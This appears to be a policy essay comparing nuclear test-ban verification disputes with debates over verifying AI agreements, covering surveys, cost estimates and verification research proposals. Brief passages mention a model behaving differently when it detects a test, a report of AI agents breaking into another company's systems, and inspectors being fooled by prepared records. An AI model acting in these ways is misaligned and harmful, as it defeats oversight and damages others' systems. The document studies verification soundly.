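The treaty of 1963 is the best evidence that technical doubt mattered. In the same summer, the same governments banned tests where they could detect them but still allowed them underground, where detection was less certain. The negotiators' disagreement had narrowed to a few inspections a year. Kennedy told Khrushchev that he would not let other national aims get in the way of an effective treaty, and he asked his envoy to seek the widest ban possible. If seismologists had been able to identify every underground explosion from abroad, the two sides would have had little reason to argue about inspections.

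But limiting the ban to detectable tests also suited both weapons programmes. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the Soviets accepted the limited treaty because their own experience had convinced them that they could continue testing underground. American officials began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, the month the treaty was signed. McCone's February memorandum also lists objections unrelated to seismology: a ban would stop work on a new American fusion weapon, and it would not bind China or France.

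There is stronger evidence from the 1980s that opponents used doubts about detection to defend another position. The Reagan and Bush administrations said openly that further limits on testing were against American interests. The agencies that judged whether a ban could be verified also opposed one. They maintained their technical objections through a decade in which detection improved and the Soviet Union offered to stop testing.

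Nancy Gallagher's history of the negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, also called *The Politics of Verification*, offers a way to reconcile the two readings. As War on the Rocks summarises her account, instruments determine what a country can detect and how often it will raise a false alarm. Political actors then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, which makes "adequate" verification a political settlement. Three and seven were both such settlements, each acceptable to one government but not to the other. Her account also explains why progress in seismology did not end the dispute. An opponent could always shift the objection from five-kiloton tests to one-kiloton tests, or from ordinary tests to decoupled ones.

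Real doubts about detection helped opponents of the ban persuade others. Just over a third of the Senate can block a treaty, so opponents only had to add enough worried senators to those who already wanted to continue testing. Kennedy had to consider those votes when he decided how many inspections to request. His demand for seven could have reflected both a sincere concern about cheating and a judgment about what the Senate would approve.

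This history supports a modest version of the fourth premise. Belief that tests could go undetected helped keep underground explosions out of the 1963 treaty's ban, and in the 1980s it gave officials a respectable reason to delay a complete ban. But it did not consistently hold back the development of detection tools, since Vela and the scientific group made progress during years of political deadlock. The worst obstruction came from officials who had other reasons to oppose a ban.

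It is impossible to determine how much beliefs about detection mattered by themselves. Seismic stations spread across the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, when its leaders already wanted to stop testing, and the Cold War ended soon afterwards. Either better monitoring or the political changes might have been enough to make the 1996 treaty possible. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 even though detection was better than ever, but by then senators were also voting on whether the United States should give up testing for good.

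## The belief that AI agreements cannot be verified

The doubts about verifying a nuclear test ban were specific. Scientists argued over whether a network of stations could tell a five-kiloton explosion from an earthquake, and research could narrow their disagreement. People who say that nobody can verify an AI agreement are often less specific. They may mean that no check is possible, that no check is reliable enough, that the checks are not ready yet, or that governments would never accept them. Which they mean affects whether to fund verification research, since the money would help if the tools are only unfinished but would be wasted if there is nothing to observe.

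### Four different claims

Koonin (2026) makes a clear case that no check is possible in *Regulating AI Development*, published by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. He ranks technologies by how easy they are to detect. Nuclear programmes come first because they need large plants and rare materials. Biological weapons come next because a company that makes DNA to order might recognise a dangerous sequence, and a government that vaccinated its people before an attack would leave traces. He puts AI last because he finds nothing comparable there. Mark Daley, who imagined the agreement on declared training runs, instead placed large clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of detection.

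Koonin and Daley have different projects in mind. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it consists of). He says nobody could tell its training, on rented computers, apart from a weather forecast. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each word or part of a word in the training data. With 15 trillion words and parts of words, the run would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a hundredth of a 10²⁷ threshold, so a duty to declare the largest runs would not cover it. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit the run because its limit is 10²⁴. The example is therefore a serious objection to that draft but a weak one to Daley's rule.

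He also writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". With the chips assumed so far, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes nearly 280 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $560 million, and the cloud company would know who was paying. A government with its own chips could train without a cloud company knowing, but it would still have to house and power the chips.

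Dodge and Hochberg (2026) come closer to the second claim in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". They point out that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". This is a good objection to rules about how people use AI, but it has little bearing on a rule about how many chips a country has or how large a model it trains. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this passage and that they edited it, so the exact wording may not be theirs.

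Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where chips are. They want strict export controls on chips, on cloud access to them, and even on chips already in circulation. They admit that present controls leak, citing a criminal case in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips. To enforce tighter controls, American officials would have to find out who holds and uses the chips, which is also the first step in verifying a limit on training. A leaky control can still be worth having if it slows a rival down, but defenders of imperfect verification reason the same way. However, Washington can tighten its export controls alone, whereas inspectors could enter Chinese data centres only if Beijing agreed.

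Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said he could see full restraint only in a world where "some truly reliable verification is possible", a remark that verification researchers quote. He makes reliable verification a condition of full restraint without declaring it impossible. That standard is demanding, but someone could share his view and still accept weaker evidence for a duty to declare large runs.

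When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he wondered whether China would pause too, and whether Americans might otherwise end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Reliable verification would help to answer the question about China, but Vance said less about verification than people sometimes infer. He didn't say that it was impossible, or that he would support a pause if it were possible.

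The third claim, that the checks are not ready, is common among people who want to build them. Janet Egan told the Center for Humane Technology that using chips to prove what they have run is still "pretty nascent". She concludes that governments should have the technology ready before they agree on what to govern. In the same interview, Tim Fist said an agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and an agreement to slow AI development could share much of their technology. Early work on that technology would then be useful whichever agreement came first.

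Dong also thinks the tools are at an early stage, but rejects the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other, so Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to develop the checks together now. These checks are tests of a model before release and tamper-evident records of its use afterwards, neither of which would verify a limit on training. Dong adds that a model, unlike a missile, may behave differently when it detects a test. A single certificate would therefore be worth little, and testing would have to continue for as long as the model was in use.

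The fourth claim is about politics. Dodge and Hochberg cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* that meaningful limits between such adversaries are politically impossible. A government might refuse inspections or the limit itself. Koonin is mostly concerned with the limit. He expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose restraint because AI already benefits them. Dong describes a dispute over inspections and testing in which Beijing suspects that tests designed around American companies' closed models serve those companies, while Washington is unconvinced by safety pledges without outside verification.

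| Claim | Who comes closest to it | What would count against it | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check is possible | Koonin | Monitors detect a large run, or the preparations for one | Research on checking AI development is pointless |
| No check is reliable enough | Dodge and Hochberg, about adversaries; Amodei leaves it open but demands high reliability for full restraint | High detection rates in tests against skilled attackers | Governments need better tools or less demanding rules |
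| The checks are not ready | Egan, Fist and Dong | A complete system works at a real data centre | Governments should fund the missing parts and start with rules that existing tools can check |
| Governments would not accept the checks | Dodge and Hochberg; Koonin, about limits more than inspections | Rivals admit each other's inspectors | Better tools help only if they make access safer or limits more attractive |

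### What policymakers believe

Advocates of verification often assume that disbelief in it drives the AI race. At a workshop in Berkeley, California, about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profit organisations agreed that talk of an inevitable arms race comes to a significant degree from the lack of robust verification. They were describing other people's reasoning, and they had an interest in this explanation because they were seeking money and staff to build verification tools. Some former officials do believe that AI agreements cannot be verified, as McGuire's phrase "impossible to verify" shows, but a few quotations are not enough to establish how common that belief is.

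The best recent evidence on American practitioners is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. Respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and congressional staff. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, supported the survey and initiated the Berkeley workshop.

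The published results don't show whether respondents thought anyone could verify an AI agreement. The closest question was whether the United States should pursue arms control agreements "specifically addressing AI-enabled weapons systems". Of the respondents, 61% said yes, 10% said no and 17% were uncertain. Another 14 people gave their own answers, mostly supporting such agreements with conditions. Some of the 14 doubted that governments could design or enforce them. A weapons agreement also differs from a limit on training runs, so the 61% may not have had anything like Daley's rule in mind.

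Respondents were less hopeful about international coordination as a way to prevent an AI catastrophe, rating it the least effective of the approaches listed. The summary of the results puts confidence in it at 44%, compared with 79% for testing and evaluating models (74% in the detailed results). Doubts about verification could explain why more people support arms control than expect coordination to work, but so could doubts about enforcement, China's intentions or the speed of diplomacy. However, the respondents did not simply want to race. When asked to weigh speed against safety, 29% favoured speed, 32% favoured safety and 38% chose a balance.

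The word "verification" comes up elsewhere in the survey with other meanings. Several respondents complained that the government cannot independently verify how AI systems behave before it uses them, which is a problem of testing. Of the 42 people who answered the questions on nuclear weapons, 59% favoured using AI to help verify nuclear treaties. Neither result shows what respondents thought about inspecting a Chinese data centre.

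The sample also limits the conclusions. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and they acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who already care about AI policy. About 68 of the 350 (19%) are known to favour arms control for AI weapons. If everyone who did not reply also favoured it, the figure would be 88%. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the survey does not show where.

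Opinions may also have changed since respondents answered the survey, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Mauro (2026) notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey opened soon after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. It closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Trump administration held its AI dialogue with China two months later.

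A better survey could measure the belief directly. Researchers could describe the same agreement to every respondent but vary the chance of detecting a large secret training run, telling some people it was 30% and others 90%. The difference in support between the groups would show how much people's decisions depend on verification rather than on other grounds. The researchers could also ask respondents to estimate the chance of detection with present tools, which would show how many think it is close to zero.

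Public remarks by Chinese leaders do not make clear whether they think AI agreements can be verified. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned about disorderly competition in AI and compared safety to the brakes of a car. He gave a reason to cooperate but no indication of whether he thinks foreign monitors could confirm that the other side was complying with an agreement.

### How disbelief could make a treaty less likely

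Officials who think verification is impossible have no reason to pay for research on it. According to the Institute for Progress, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even on an optimistic count, and no organisation is responsible for having the tools ready when governments need them. Disbelief could explain why the field is so small, but there are other possible explanations. The field is young, and most of the work is too far from a commercial product for companies to pay for it. A government that wants to race also has little use for the tools, even if it thinks they would work.

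The test-ban precedent favours this last explanation. The United States funded Project Vela, the seismology programme, despite doubts about detection. Vela began in 1959, while the United States was negotiating a ban and needed to know whether tests could be detected. IFP, which cites Vela as a model for AI, describes it as a project to verify the 1963 treaty, but it began four years before that treaty. The government seems to have funded the research because it was already interested in an agreement. If the same holds for AI, persuading officials that verification is possible may achieve little until they also want an agreement.

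Disbelief could also keep leaders from telling their diplomats to negotiate limits. This fits the measures that Washington and Beijing agreed between September and November 2026, which contain no verification. But the two governments started talking while verification tools were still immature. When the host of the Center for Humane Technology interview suggested that Mythos had prompted the talks, Fist agreed. He thought both governments were afraid that criminals or terrorists would obtain a model with similar abilities. If he is right, the governments started talking because of a new danger and didn't need new verification tools to do so.

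American domestic policy supports the same conclusion. Koonin recounts that President Trump withdrew an ambitious draft order on frontier AI because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership. The order he issued in June 2026 only invites companies to share their models with government evaluators. Doubts about foreign cheating cannot explain why that order is voluntary, because American courts and regulators can already compel American companies to produce records, and IFP thinks the government could enforce domestic rules without any new technology. Fear of falling behind China may explain it, since a strict domestic rule would bind only American firms, and so may a preference for growth. Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

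The claim that nobody can verify a treaty is convenient for its opponents because it sounds technical and is hard for supporters to answer while the tools are unfinished. We can test how much the argument matters to someone by asking whether they would still object if verification were perfect. Dodge and Hochberg would, because they think China wants arms control in order to slow the leader down, and they want the United States to move as quickly as possible. One of their historical examples is about enforcement. They note that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond.

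Koonin would probably object too. He expects countries to break any agreement once it becomes expensive. He compares AI with climate policy, where governments signed the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements and then fell far short of their aims. Other countries could see much of that shortfall, so better monitoring would not have prevented it. The conclusions of both papers would be nearly the same without the passages on verification. Those passages may still persuade readers who have no other objection, as doubts about seismology did in the Senate, but nobody has measured whether they do.

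### Fearing a rival's race or wanting to win it

Governments may also race because each expects the other to. A simple model separates this fear from a preference for competition. Suppose a government values restraint by both sides at 6, racing by both at 0, racing alone at 4 and holding back alone at −9. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 6*q* − 9(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 4*q*. Restraint is better only if

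*q* > 9/11 ≈ 82%.

Two governments with these values would both prefer mutual restraint, but they would still race if each thought there was only a 70% chance that the other would hold back. Verification could change the result without making either side trust the other. If early warning let a government resume its own work in time, it might lose 3 instead of 9 by holding back alone. Each side would then need only a 60% chance that the other would hold back, so at 70% both would choose restraint.

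Now suppose that racing alone is worth 8 instead of 4. Racing is then always the better choice, even for a government that is certain its rival will hold back, because 8 is more than 6. Reassuring this government about its rival won't change its choice. Verification could help only by letting the rival detect the government's own cheating and respond in a way that makes cheating worse than restraint.

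Vance's question fits the first set of values, since he worried about pausing alone, and so does Amodei's condition. Dodge and Hochberg are closer to the second, because they want the United States to keep a decisive technical advantage over its adversaries. But public statements are weak evidence. A government that wanted to win would have every reason to say it was racing only because it could not trust its rival. The way to test that claim is to offer the government good verification and see whether it still refuses, but nobody can make that offer yet.

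Participants at the Berkeley workshop largely agreed on a first design, in which operators declare their computing jobs and a verifier checks them with devices attached to existing data centres. They reached no clear consensus on how far a tested, ready system would change political leaders' decisions. Participants argued that it could change them because fear of a rival's progress is the most common reason people give for racing, and verification addresses that fear directly. But they also observed that countries currently seem to think the rewards of faster AI outweigh the risks, and they did not expect the mere possibility of verification to change that. These doubts carry more weight because the participants are building the tools and have good reason to be optimistic about them.

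Even pessimists have a reason to build verification tools. If a disaster convinced leaders that AI was extremely dangerous, they might want an agreement within months, and they could use only the tools that already existed. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and there is a 5% chance that leaders will want an agreement while its results are still useful. The programme breaks even if having the tools ready would be worth $2 billion in that case. That is small compared with the damage the agreement would be meant to prevent, although the calculation assumes that the programme succeeds.

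### What the July letter asks governments to do

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI systems take over more of AI research. They did not ask for a treaty or an immediate pause. Their request fits the third claim, that the tools are possible but missing. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the letter warns of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

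IFP finds the letter vague and notes that it gives no specific justification for its main claims. IFP proposes a narrower meaning for "pacing", in which governments and companies would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and treat these as thresholds. Developers who crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely.

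Two countries could do something that precise only if they could verify it. IFP thinks a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on blunt measures, such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres. Without better tools, it warns, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". Immature tools might therefore make a treaty less likely even if leaders have no mistaken beliefs about verification, because they may correctly see that the only agreements they could check today are ones they do not want.

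IFP asks the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to lead a consortium with industry that would set goals, distribute grants and build test sites. It also wants a complete data centre designed for verification, and research programmes at the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Hardware would be a large expense, since a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions.

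The most informative proposal is a competition in which teams from governments or companies try to cheat on mock agreements. Each team would receive a small cluster and make agreements with the others, for example to run finished models but not train new ones. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught or for proving that another team had broken one. The results could be used to estimate detection rates, which are needed to calculate whether an agreement would deter cheating. If teams tried to cheat 20 times and were caught 16 times, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. That whole range is above the 20% needed to deter a small violation, but it would remain unclear whether the system met the 83% needed to deter a large one. IFP cautions that no competition would attract attacks as strong as those of a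 major power's intelligence agencies.

These requests show what advocates want more than what governments have paid for. The National Science Foundation has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, a programme for technical problems that universities and companies cannot easily solve. IFP suggests using the programme for verification, but the foundation has not necessarily agreed. IFP also wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, but that would cover all of the centre's work, not only verification. The field receives some public support indirectly, since Lucid Computing's test site is in a government-funded research institute in Europe.

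The industry-funded ZPrize competitions are a small precedent. They paid out more than $4 million to speed up zero-knowledge cryptography, and average speedups ranged from about 2 to 11 times, with 150 times in one category. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the original task, an 11-fold speedup still leaves it at about 90 times. Modest prizes can speed up a well-defined task, but making such proofs practical would take several more rounds.

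Other parts of the same package could make China less willing to cooperate. IFP estimates that American models are about eight months ahead, and it recommends tighter chip controls and more intelligence collection on Chinese AI companies. It argues that a longer lead would give Washington more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. But Dong already complains that the language of AI safety gives export controls "a respectable name", and a Chinese official would find the proposals for shared verification listed among measures to keep China behind.

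### Claiming too much for the tools

Supporters of verification can also mislead governments by overstating technology's role in past agreements. In the Center for Humane Technology interview with Egan and Fist, the host, Tristan Harris, said that nuclear non-proliferation happened largely because of technology. Fist then said that people cite CargoScan, the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, as the key to the INF Treaty. The prospect of a scanner may have helped the negotiators, but CargoScan was not in regular use until more than two years after the two governments signed the treaty.

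Fist also called the comprehensive test ban a success because no country that signed it has tested since. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the countries known to have tested after it opened for signature, never signed. His claim is disputed because the United States has accused China, which did sign, of testing.

In the same conversation, Egan explained that existing AI chips can sign a statement about what they have run. Harris inferred that if every chip used this feature, people could find out whether anyone in the world was training a model. Egan corrected him, saying that the feature lets a chip's user prove a claim voluntarily, which a cheater would not want to do.

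Exaggeration is especially risky with this audience. Many of the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distrusted AI companies' marketing, and one complained that the companies' models "fail drastically" in national security work. If advocates promised such people a secure verification system and attackers then broke it, sceptics could cite the failure as a reason to distrust every other tool. Overselling also undermines the case for funding research, because a finished technology would not need it.

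IFP is more careful, leaving open whether power meters could distinguish training from inference if the operator disguised one as the other or tampered with the meters. It is also cautious about AI inspectors, trusted AI systems that would examine a rival's records, report only whether the rival had kept the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. The rival could prepare records to fool the inspector, so IFP expects a constant contest between the two and recommends comparing the inspector's answer with other evidence.
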